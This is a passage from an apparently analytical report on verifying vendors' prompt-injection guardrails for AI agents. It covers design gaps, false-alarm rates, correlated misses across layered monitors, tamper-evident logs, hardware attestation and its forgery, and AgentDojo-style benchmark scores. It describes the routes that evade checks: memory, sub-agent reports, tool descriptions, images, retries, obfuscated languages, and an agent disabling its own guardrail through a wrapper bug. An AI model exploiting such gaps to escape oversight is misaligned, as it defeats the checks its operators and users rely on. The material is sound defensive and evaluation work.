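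As for size, a language model has millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read them to confirm that it will flag every payroll request. People can read a short list of rules, but the rules may not fit the question. Anderson's monitor looked up whether a user had permission to open a file, which has a definite answer. A guardrail usually has to decide whether a paragraph is malicious, and no list of rules can settle that. The attachment rule in Dana's pipeline comes closest to a reference monitor, because it checks only where the email is going and whether she has approved it. Controls of that kind are a form of containment.

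Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *fail-safe defaults*, explains why a broken guardrail is hard to notice. Under this principle, a system denies access unless something grants it, so a mistake tends to block legitimate requests, and somebody complains. A system that allows access unless a check finds a reason to deny it tends to fail by allowing too much, which nobody may notice in normal use. An injection classifier is of this second kind, so if it stopped working, Dana's company would just see fewer alarms.

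### Routes that designs miss

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, a page of design guidance, lists five routes into an agent: user messages, tool outputs, messages between agents, retrieved content and memory. It describes retrieved content, such as web pages and documents, as the route developers most often leave unchecked. The list is a good start, but it doesn't mention images or retries.

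Memory is difficult to defend because an attack can take effect well after it arrives. If Dana's assistant keeps notes between sessions, the payroll request could enter the notes on Monday and reach the model on Thursday, when it would look like something the assistant wrote. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that injections can persist in memory, spread between agents and reappear in later decisions. If the program checks the notes when it reads them as well as when it writes them, an updated classifier may catch text that an older version missed.

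Messages from sub-agents have the same borrowed authority. Dana's pipeline checks the task sent to the sub-agent but lists no check for the report that the sub-agent sends back, even though the sub-agent has just read mail from strangers.

When a model call fails, the program usually tries again, perhaps with a different model. If the retry code calls the model directly instead of through the function that contains the guardrail, the second attempt runs unchecked. This is more a programming oversight than a conceptual one. Saltzer and Schroeder had this sort of path in mind when they included recovery.

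Tool metadata is easy to forget to check because the program loads it before any work begins. In Matsuzaki's sample loop, the program sends the tool descriptions to the model but gives the guardrail only the conversation and the operator's instructions. This is harmless in the sample because the developer wrote both tools. If the same code were connected to a third-party MCP server, the model would read tool descriptions from an outside source that the guardrail had never checked.

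A check that reads only text fails on images. A scanned invoice can contain the payroll request as part of the picture. A text classifier then receives nothing, or only what a separate character-recognition program extracted, while a main model that accepts images may read the whole request.

A check on the model's entire input before every call would cover most of these routes, provided it could process images and also ran on retries. But it would have to reprocess the same long conversation at each step, and that extra work explains why designers leave some input unchecked.

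### False alarms across twenty checks

Suppose one of Dana's tasks involves five tool calls and four internal model calls. With a check before and after each, that makes 18 checks, and the ones on her request and on the final answer bring the total to 20. If each check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs, and they err independently, the chance that at least one interrupts a harmless task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{20} \approx 9.5\%.$$

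So a filter that seems excellent on a single check would disrupt about one task in ten. To keep that to 1% of tasks, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of what it reads at each check.

The checks may well share some of their false alarms, since several of them read the same email. If all 20 objected to the same tasks, only 0.5% of tasks would be affected. But a combined system can also do worse than tests of its parts suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model. They estimated from tests of each safeguard alone that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the text that later ones receive. The harmless prompts came from benchmarks, some of them designed to measure mistaken refusals, so the refusal rate for ordinary office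 mail should be much lower. The gap between the estimated and measured rates is therefore more useful to a buyer than the 83% figure itself.

A separate problem is that real attacks are rare. In the last section's example, ten emails in every 10,000 carried an attack. Suppose only one does, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail. Out of a million emails, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

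$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%,$$

or about one in a hundred. A security analyst who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and after a few weeks some analysts would do just that. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the ratio. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would make roughly half the alarms real.

AWS warns that vaguely defined topic filters cause false positives, which push teams to weaken the guardrails or turn them off. After a team does this, the design document still shows a check at every point.

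### The time that checks take

In Matsuzaki's demonstration, each check added between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the six checks together added more than ten seconds to a single request. If Dana's 20 checks took as long on average and ran one after another, she would wait about 35 seconds longer for her summary. These timings come from one demonstration of one product, and a small classifier can be much faster, but they show how much delay a pipeline can add when it uses a model to judge "every call".

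A designer can avoid some of the delay by running checks alongside the work. TrueFoundry starts the model call at the same time as the input check and cancels the call if the check fails, so a clean request loses almost no time. This is safe as long as the model is only writing text and nobody receives it before the check passes. An agent can also call tools, so its design has to hold back any tool call until the check passes, and a reviewer should confirm that the document guarantees this.

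Another option is to use a smaller, faster model as a filter. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that such a filter is usually less capable than the main model, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that only the main model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would slow every request and raise its cost. Red Hat also claims that researchers have proven guardrails will always be vulnerable in this way, but its argument doesn't support a claim that strong. A designer can use the slower, more capable filter for the few steps that matter most, such as sending mail, and quick checks elsewhere.

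Remembering verdicts also saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder's scepticism applies here, because a tool description that was harmless in June may contain an instruction in July. The rule in Dana's pipeline handles this because a changed description no longer matches the approved copy, whereas a design that approved tools by name would miss the change.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Vendors justify the expense of these checks by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, then only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if half of the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the other two, 5% get through, which is fifty times as many, even though each layer still misses only 10% on its own.

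For two layers that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation. Call the shares of attacks that the two layers miss $a$ and $b$, and the correlation between their misses $r$. The share that gets past both is

$$ab + r\,s_a s_b, \quad \text{where } s_x = \sqrt{x(1-x)}.$$

The first term is the multiplication argument. The second is what shared misses add, and it disappears only when $r$ is zero.

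Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these quantities for checks on proposed agent actions. The test set had 560 actions that should be blocked. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both missed it in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43.

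Three judges from a single vendor come close to the worked example. Individually, they missed 10.5%, 10.5% and 17% of the 560 actions. If their errors had been independent, about one action would have got past all three, but 26 did (4.6%). Pairing one of the judges with the pattern list worked much better. The list missed 13.4% alone, but the pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independent errors would produce. The list also caught 22 of the 26 actions that all three judges missed.

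A judge from a different company may not help as much. A fourth judge, from another vendor, appeared to catch 21 of the 26, but it had only flagged eight of those for human review. If nobody is there to review them, those eight aren't catches. Counting such flags as misses raises that judge's own miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%. Yang also tested a judge from a third vendor, which shared about as many misses with the others as they did with each other.

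The pattern list missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from cloud administration, an area its rules didn't target. When Yang added rules for that area, the list's overall score improved, but the new rules caught nothing that the judges as a group had missed. Yang also notes that the study failed to detect a correlation between rules and judges, which is weaker than proving independence. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who had read the 174 patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

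*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two plausible reasons why layers fail together: the same input fools layers from one model family, and layers that can't parse a language all miss attacks written in it. Its example is Telugu written in another script, which neither the input filter nor the output filter can parse. Some attacks may also be hard for any check to recognise. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from such difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so we can't tell from the data how much the judges' similarity contributes.

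A layer can also contribute nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of four of their seven safeguards so that each would block 1% of ordinary instructions, a common sort of setting. They then sent 800 attack prompts through each safeguard. Two of those four blocked none, and the other two blocked seven and 30. A separate model trained to recognise harmful content blocked 786. The full stack of seven let through 2.3% of the attackers' goals, against 3% for that model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The attacks were jailbreaks against an older seven-billion-parameter model, so the percentages are weak evidence about injection in current agents. Still, a vendor could truthfully have drawn this stack as seven layers of protection, even though one layer did nearly all of the blocking.

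### What a design review can establish

If a design document is accurate, a reviewer can use it to list every place where outside text enters a model's input and every place where a model's output triggers an action, then look for a check on each path between them. A single path without a check disproves the claim that the pipeline checks every call, and the reviewer can find it without sending any attacks.

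The opposite conclusion is harder to reach because the list of paths might be incomplete, but some designs make it much easier. The Frontier Model Forum calls the *harness*, the program that runs an agent's loop and manages its tools, a natural control point, since the agent's actions pass through it. If only the harness holds the passwords for the models and tools, code that bypasses it can't use them, and the reviewer only has to confirm that nothing else has the passwords. If developers instead have to remember to call a guardrail function at every step, the reviewer has to read all the code, and reread it after each release.

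Design review can also cover paths that no tester tried. Anderson argued that when a team the military hired to break into a system found nothing, the system's security was still unknown. He wanted a design that people could analyse, followed by a demonstration that the finished system matched it. A design document allows the analysis, but showing that the system matches the design requires evidence from the running system, such as logs.

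Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on a secret design, partly so that sceptical users could examine it. The table that Dana's company received reveals no detector settings, but a buyer can still use it to find gaps. It has no row for saved notes, images, retries or the sub-agent's report, and in one row an internal model call goes ahead if the check is slow. The vendor would have to close those gaps, or state them as exceptions, before it could claim to check every route.

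## Logs and attestation as proof that the checks ran

Even an accurate design document can't show Dana's company what happened to her mail this morning. The check on the summary may have timed out, letting the call go ahead without it. It may have run with a threshold so high that it flagged nothing. Or the vendor may have replaced the classifier with a cheaper one. In each case Dana would get a summary and no alarm, so she would notice no difference. Her company can't look inside the vendor's servers, so it has to ask for evidence from the running system.

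### What a vendor's log can show

A log is the simplest evidence that a check ran. If the vendor records every check with its verdict, its duration and the guardrail's version, Dana's company can look up the summary call and find the timeout. Commercial logs already contain some useful details. Microsoft tells customers that its Copilot audit records identify the plugins used in an interaction and the model's name, version and provider.

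But a log can have unintended gaps. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without recording the access in the audit log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) covered the repair that August. In Copilot Studio, Datadog Security Labs found that changes to some agent settings produced no log events, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The Copilot Studio gap is more worrying here because somebody would misconfigure a guardrail by changing a setting.

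In both cases, outsiders found the gap by performing an action themselves and then checking whether the log recorded it, a test a buyer can run in an afternoon.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An ordinary log also depends on the vendor's honesty, since whoever runs the server can edit the file after an incident. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if anybody alters the data. Each record $e_i$ includes the hash of the one before it:

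$$e_i.\text{prev} = H(e_{i-1}).$$

If somebody changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log like this for agents and tampered with it at ten positions in a run of 10,000 synthetic events. With a plain log, none of the tampering was detected. The hash chain detected every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final record because there was no later record to check it against. Sealing the records in batches of 100, with one hash for each batch, caught those changes too.

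Neither method caught a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people. A dishonest vendor could likewise rewrite the entire log and recompute all the hashes. The recorder detected all ten forks only when it also published each batch's hash on a public blockchain, where the operator couldn't change it later. Publishing the hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events at projected fees, and the recorder added about 48 microseconds to each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamping service or a shared public log may be simpler and cheaper for a vendor and a customer who already agree on an auditor.

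Their format has a field for the guardrails that evaluated each action, their verdicts and the policy version in force. This is almost exactly what Dana's company needs, but the vendor's own software fills in the field. If that software writes "passed" for a check that never ran, the hash chain will preserve the false record. If a retry bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal.

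### Auditors and planted emails

An auditor with access to the vendor's systems can compare the log with other records. For example, the auditor could pick 200 model calls from the billing data and look for the matching guardrail calls, then read the threshold from the live configuration. This would probably expose any of the three failures, though only for the period the auditor examined.

Few outsiders get that kind of access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), one of several recent proposals for checking which model a service really uses, notes that external auditors typically see only the interface that users see. Contracts can limit them further. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) read the terms of nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that six either restrict benchmarking outright or ban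 competitive uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

If its contract allows, Dana's company can run a test without outside help by sending her mailbox a harmless email with an instruction that the guardrail should catch. If she gets a notice instead of the message, a check ran on that route at that moment. If a check silently skips 1% of emails, 100 test emails have about a 63% chance of including at least one that it skips, and 300 have about a 95% chance.

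A miss could mean either that the check didn't run or that it ran and judged the email harmless. The company and the vendor could agree on a test phrase that the guardrail must always flag, so that any miss would mean a skipped check. But then a filter that recognised only that phrase would pass every test.

Researchers face the same ambiguity when they use test queries to check whether a provider has substituted another model for the advertised one, a problem that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalised. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that most such methods compare the service with a single reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings appears to be cheating. A vendor that adjusted a threshold to reduce false alarms could look from outside as if it had replaced its classifier.

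### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Hardware can provide evidence that doesn't rely on the vendor's word. A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can produce an *attestation*, which is a statement that a particular program ran there, signed by the hardware or the cloud platform. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's response had gone through a specific guardrail. The procedure has five steps.

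1. The developer publishes the source code of a wrapper program $f$. It contains the guardrail and its settings, and everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through it.
2. The developer starts $f$ in the trusted environment. The platform computes a measurement $m$, which is a hash of the program, so changing a single line of the guardrail would change $m$.
3. The developer loads the private agent into $f$. The agent isn't part of the measurement, so its prompts can stay secret.
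4. For a user's request $x$, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response $r$. It computes $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$, and the platform signs a document containing both $m$ and $d$.
5. The user checks the platform's signature, computes the expected $m$ from the public code, and recomputes $d$ from the request and the response. If everything matches, the published program produced that response to that request.

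The developer can't forge the document because only the platform holds the signing key. The user can check the document without contacting the developer or an auditor.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted environment. Inside the enclave, the agent could reach a language model only through a local server that applied the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. This restriction is the part of the design relevant to a promise to check "every internal model call". The signed document doesn't list the calls, but anyone who reads the public code can look for a route around the guardrail, and the measurement shows that the same code was running.

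They then simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with a changed byte in the attestation, and all 100 with a changed response. Standard cryptography should catch such changes every time, so these trials mainly show that the team implemented it correctly. None of the trials involved an attempt to break into the environment.

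Running in the trusted environment made guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and the user could verify it in about 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mostly because the whole system has to fit in memory. For a month of continuous use, the prices were roughly $138 and $7.50. A company that sells security software could easily afford the difference, although a service with many users would need many such machines.

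### A valid proof around a weak guardrail

The content guardrail in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and a valid attestation could have accompanied every miss. It also wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones. The second guardrail checked facts and caught 81% of false claims. Neither was built to detect injection, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attested guardrail would have stopped the white paragraph in Dana's email.

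This is the main reason Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety. For a claim of top-tier defence, the proof is strong evidence that the guardrail ran but no evidence that the guardrail resists attacks. The researchers also worry that a malicious developer could study the guardrail, which has to be public, and build an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice with a genuine proof attached. An outsider who sends poisoned emails could study the same public code.

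The user also has to trust several things that the proof doesn't cover, including the wrapper. If a bug in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the trusted environment, the agent could switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement, which is taken at the start. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only prompts, not executable code, into the wrapper. A wrapper could also let a response through whenever its guardrail times out. The attestation would still be valid because the published program ran as written, so a buyer also has to read the error-handling code.

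Outside services also limit what attestation can prove. In the experiment, both the agent's main model and Llama Guard ran on other companies' computers. The attestation covered the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on its verdict, but not Llama Guard itself. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, makes the general point that a boundary around one component doesn't automatically protect the rest of the agent's pipeline.

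In one version, the agent itself could ask for an attestation during a chat, but the signed document did not include the user's request. That document proves that the response passed through the guardrail, but not which request the response answered.

### Who holds the machine

Finally, the user has to trust whoever makes and houses the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations. The team built a device that sits between the processor and its memory, using second-hand parts that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By watching for repeats, the team recovered a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.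 With that key they could sign an attestation for any program, even with no protected environment running. They also extracted signing keys from software running in AMD's protected environment.

Intel (2025) replied that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. The risk to a buyer therefore depends on where the vendor's machines are. A vendor that keeps its own servers in its own building has the access needed to forge the proof and may have a motive. One that rents machines from a large cloud provider would need the provider's help, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) rates guarded data centres as more resistant. Jin and colleagues openly rely on such a provider, Amazon, which already hosts the agent.

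### Attesting every dispatch

Proof-of-Guardrail attests one response at a time. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) comes closer to the composite claim by attesting a whole run, including each task handed to a sub-agent. A planning model first lists the expected tool calls from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence it. A monitor inside the trusted environment then compares each proposed call with the list and records the result in a hash chain. One hardware signature covers the complete record. A verifier can confirm that the record contains exactly one branch for every dispatched task and a check for every call.

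On 400 test cases adapted from a public collection of injection attacks, the monitor blocked every unauthorised call the agents attempted and allowed every authorised one. This result was almost guaranteed, because the monitor permits only calls that exactly match the plan, and the tools returned placeholder text. A less rigid check used a language model to judge whether disclosures of personal data broke privacy law, and with one of the three agents it stopped only 81.8% of the forbidden disclosures. The records of its mistaken approvals would be just as authentic as the records of its correct decisions.

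Recording and signing added less than 1% to the running time, on top of the overhead of the trusted environment, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. The time signing takes is therefore a weak reason for not attesting every step. The prototype ran on Intel's environment, but the design would also work on other makers' hardware. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks like those Chuang and colleagues carried out from their threat model.

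### Linking the tested version to the served one

Even a perfect record of today's checks doesn't show that the system running today is the one that passed earlier tests. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public way to link the running system to the tested one at the nine model companies. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and they count even that as partial. None lets an outsider verify that the system answering a request is the one in the safety report. They scored public documents and interfaces, so a company may well have better internal records.

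You can't reliably tell from a model's name alone which version is running. DeepSeek used the identifier "deepseek-chat" for ten successive documented releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall also count undisclosed changes to safety classifiers and system prompts as silent updates, even when the model stays the same. Those changes may matter more for injection defences than a new model does. Abraham and Bucknall found one company, the hosting service Replicate, that identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents, which suggests that identifying the exact version deployed is technically feasible.

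*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to link an audit result to the model a developer serves. An auditor loads encrypted test code and data into the trusted environment, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. When the developer later serves the model from another such environment, the program runs it only if its hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit result. Neither side has to show its files to the other, so a vendor could keep its collection of attacks secret and still allow a verifiable test.

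The prototype ran a small Llama model at only 1.84 tokens a second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and 12 cents on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the overhead came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics hardware to cut it to a factor of perhaps five. The tests covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, but again not prompt injection.

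A hash of the model alone wouldn't be enough for Dana's assistant, because the vendor could loosen a filter without changing the model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting the model, filters, sampling settings and serving code together, with a signed log of every change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an outside verifier compare the running system with a list of approved hashes published in advance. If the vendor listed version 4.2, including its thresholds and timeout rules, and somebody later relaxed the mail filter, the hashes would no longer match. Dana's company would then know that the old test results no longer applied to its assistant, and could ask for new ones.

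## Scores on fixed sets of attacks

The vendor can produce new results most quickly with a static test, which runs the assistant against a fixed list of attacks written without regard to its defences. Unlike design documents and logs, the results are evidence of resistance. Many published scores come from a test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built, mostly at ETH Zurich, and described in *AgentDojo* (2024).

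### A bill, a bank account and three scores

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite with mail, calendar and files, the chat program Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Each has invented data, tools that read and change the data, a list of user tasks and a list of attacker's goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting produces the security cases. The office suite has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and the bank has 16 and 9, which makes 97 tasks and

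$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629 \text{ cases.}$$

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test program places the attacker's text in data the agent will read and lets the agent work until it stops. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank separately for the payment the user wanted and for a transfer to the attacker. Neither check uses a language model, which the injection might also fool.

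AgentDojo reports three scores. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the attack succeeds. An agent that completes neither the user's tasks nor the attacker's therefore does well on attack success rate but badly on utility under attack.

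In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that some test cases were flawed because the injected text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill. Even an agent that ignored the attack couldn't have paid that bill correctly. After they repaired these cases and loosened some overly strict checks, the utility under attack of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

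An attack can also fail because the agent isn't competent enough to carry it out. In one travel task, the attacker's goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and then email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never managed both. As Hofer and colleagues point out, AgentDojo can run each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which shows whether the agent is capable of it.

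### Testing the classifier without the agent

It takes less work to test a guardrail on its own, by giving it labelled examples and counting its mistakes. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten open-source injection classifiers this way. The attacks came from BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections embedded in realistic emails (11,250) and tables (22,550). Since BIPIA contains only attacks, the testers added 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset.

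The PIGuard classifier caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks. One from Deepset caught nearly all of both. Sentinel caught 82% of the email attacks but only 2% of the table attacks, so a vendor that had tested it only on emails would have greatly overestimated how well it detects table attacks.

Mozilla.ai published precision (the share of alarms that were real) instead of false positive rates, but the rates can be calculated from it. PIGuard's precision on the email set was 79%. It caught about 10,800 attacks, so it must also have raised about 2,900 false alarms, or roughly 26% of the harmless prompts. The same calculation gives about 56% for Deepset and 6% for Sentinel. Few companies would tolerate a mail filter that stopped a quarter of their harmless mail, although Mozilla.ai considered PIGuard permissive enough to let harmless prompts through.

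Even so, we can't apply the 26% to Dana's inbox, because the test contained no harmless emails. A classifier that flagged everything resembling an email would have scored perfectly on the email set.

Mozilla.ai also gave two judging models 13,054 tool calls that an agent had proposed, some correct and some faulty. The faults were things like missing details or an irrelevant tool, so this wasn't a test of injection. Both models did poorly. One of them, FlowJudge, disagreed with itself so much that agreement between its runs was only 0.26 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three runs on the same correct call, it gave two failing marks and one pass. A vendor that uses a judging model should therefore run each case several times. (Neither model was made for judging tool calls, as Mozilla.ai acknowledges.)

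A classifier test can't show whether the agent would have obeyed the text that the classifier missed, or whether the user's work would have survived the alarms. PIGuard's results on AgentDojo show why this matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, report that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to 0.0% with every agent model they tried. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless content that the agent needed. Two members of the team had helped to develop PIGuard, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. (Attacks adapted to the defence got through in 28.0% of cases on one model.)

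### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Other recent tests show the same trade-off. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool filter, which withholds tools that the user's task doesn't seem to need. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks through the instruction files that users add to agents, used two large general-purpose models as judges. The judges received the user's task and everything the agent had done so far, and decided at each step whether to let the agent continue. Bhagwatkar and colleagues developed a "Sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove the suspicious parts.

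*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), by the developers of a competing product, tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's general safety filter. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), also by developers presenting their own guard, used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in injections.

| Guardrail | Test | Who ran it | Attacks missed or successful | False alarms or lost work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
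| PIGuard | AgentDojo, several agent models | Ma and colleagues, including two of its developers | 0.0% | Ordinary tasks completed fell by a quarter to a half |
| AgentDojo's built-in detector | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 8.0% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 41% |
| Sanitizer | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Bhagwatkar and colleagues, its developers | 0.0% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 74% |
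| Tool filter | AgentDojo's bank, three agent models | Sakib and colleagues | 0.0% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 65% to 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | 200 agent runs, two types of attack | *SkillHarm* | 4% and 12% | Blocked 42% and 40% of runs without a successful attack |
| Sonnet 5 as judge | The same runs | *SkillHarm* | 36% and 44% | Blocked 26% and 14% of runs without a successful attack |
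| Llama Guard 4 | English injection prompts | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a competitor's developers | 34% | 5% to 24% on three other sets |
| Granite | NotInject | *Safety Reconstructed*, a competitor's developers | Not part of the test | 1.8% with one suspicious word, 10.6% with three |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the tests differ too much. In particular, a guardrail's false positive rate depends heavily on the harmless material in the test, so a vendor could truthfully advertise very different rates for the same guardrail. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged up to 24% of examples in one of the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* sets, at most 2.7% in any part of NotInject, and 0.1% in a jailbreak study, *GuardrailAgent* (2026).

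A low attack success rate can also be due to the agent model rather than the guardrail. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with no added defence, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. A company could add a guardrail that did nothing to this model and still advertise an attack success rate of 0.3%. Buyers should therefore also ask for the score without the guardrail.

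The agent model affects how much a defence appears to help. The developers of Progent, a system of rules for tool calls, reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% on a small open model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, who ran that test, work for the security company LaunchSafe and did not build Progent.

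Results also depend on what users ask for. Ma and colleagues' attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For the two more specific kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. If Dana mostly gives her assistant open-ended jobs, a score based on precise requests will understate her risk.

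### What a perfect score supports

Suppose the vendor runs all 629 cases and no attack succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{629}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{629} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{629} \approx 0.48\%.$$

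(The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.) At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0048)^{100} \approx 38\%.$$

Even if every assumption holds, a product with a perfect score on 629 cases could still fail more than a third of the time against a moderately persistent attacker.

It is good practice to print this uncertainty beside the zero. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does so for false alarms, reporting none in 125 harmless prompts with a 95% interval of 0% to 2.9%. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives intervals for two of the three versions of a small model tested on AgentDojo's easiest tasks, but prints 0.00% without one for the third. Its percentages fit a test of 330 cases, which would put the upper bound for that zero at about 0.9%. The second-best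 version had an attack success rate of 0.91%, or three cases, so the zero is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

The bigger difficulty is that AgentDojo's cases aren't independent. The 629 cases contain only 27 attacker's goals, each repeated across 16 to 40 user tasks, and most scores come from one standard wording of the attack. An agent that refuses to email a security code while checking the calendar will probably refuse while looking for a file as well. Statisticians adjust for this by estimating an effective sample size,

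$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ is the number in each group of similar cases and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. AgentDojo has about 23 cases per goal. With a modest correlation of 0.1, its 629 cases are worth about 195 independent ones, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of about 1.5%. If all the cases with the same goal stood or fell together, there would be only 27 real trials and the bound would be over 10%.

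No formula can correct for an attack wording or route that the test left out. For example, Sakib and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through 403 AgentDojo cases with the attack in a tool's output, and the attack never succeeded. If those cases were treated as independent trials, the upper bound on its success rate would be 0.74%. But when the researchers put the same text in the tool's description, it succeeded in 18% to 41% of cases, depending on the setting.

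Other models' scores also depended on the route, as GPT-5.4's did. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models in the study, 35 swapped rank when the text moved from the tool's output to its description. GPT-4.1 was much more vulnerable through outputs (54.9% against 6.8%), and Gemini 3 Flash through descriptions (74.6% against 8.8%). For most models, testing only outputs hid little extra risk (the median was 1.4 percentage points). But a vendor can't know whether its model is an exception until it tests both routes, and its claim covers tool injection as well as poisoned mail.

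### One try, many tries and many attackers

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends testing repeated attempts because attackers can often try again. In an early experiment by its AI centre, repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

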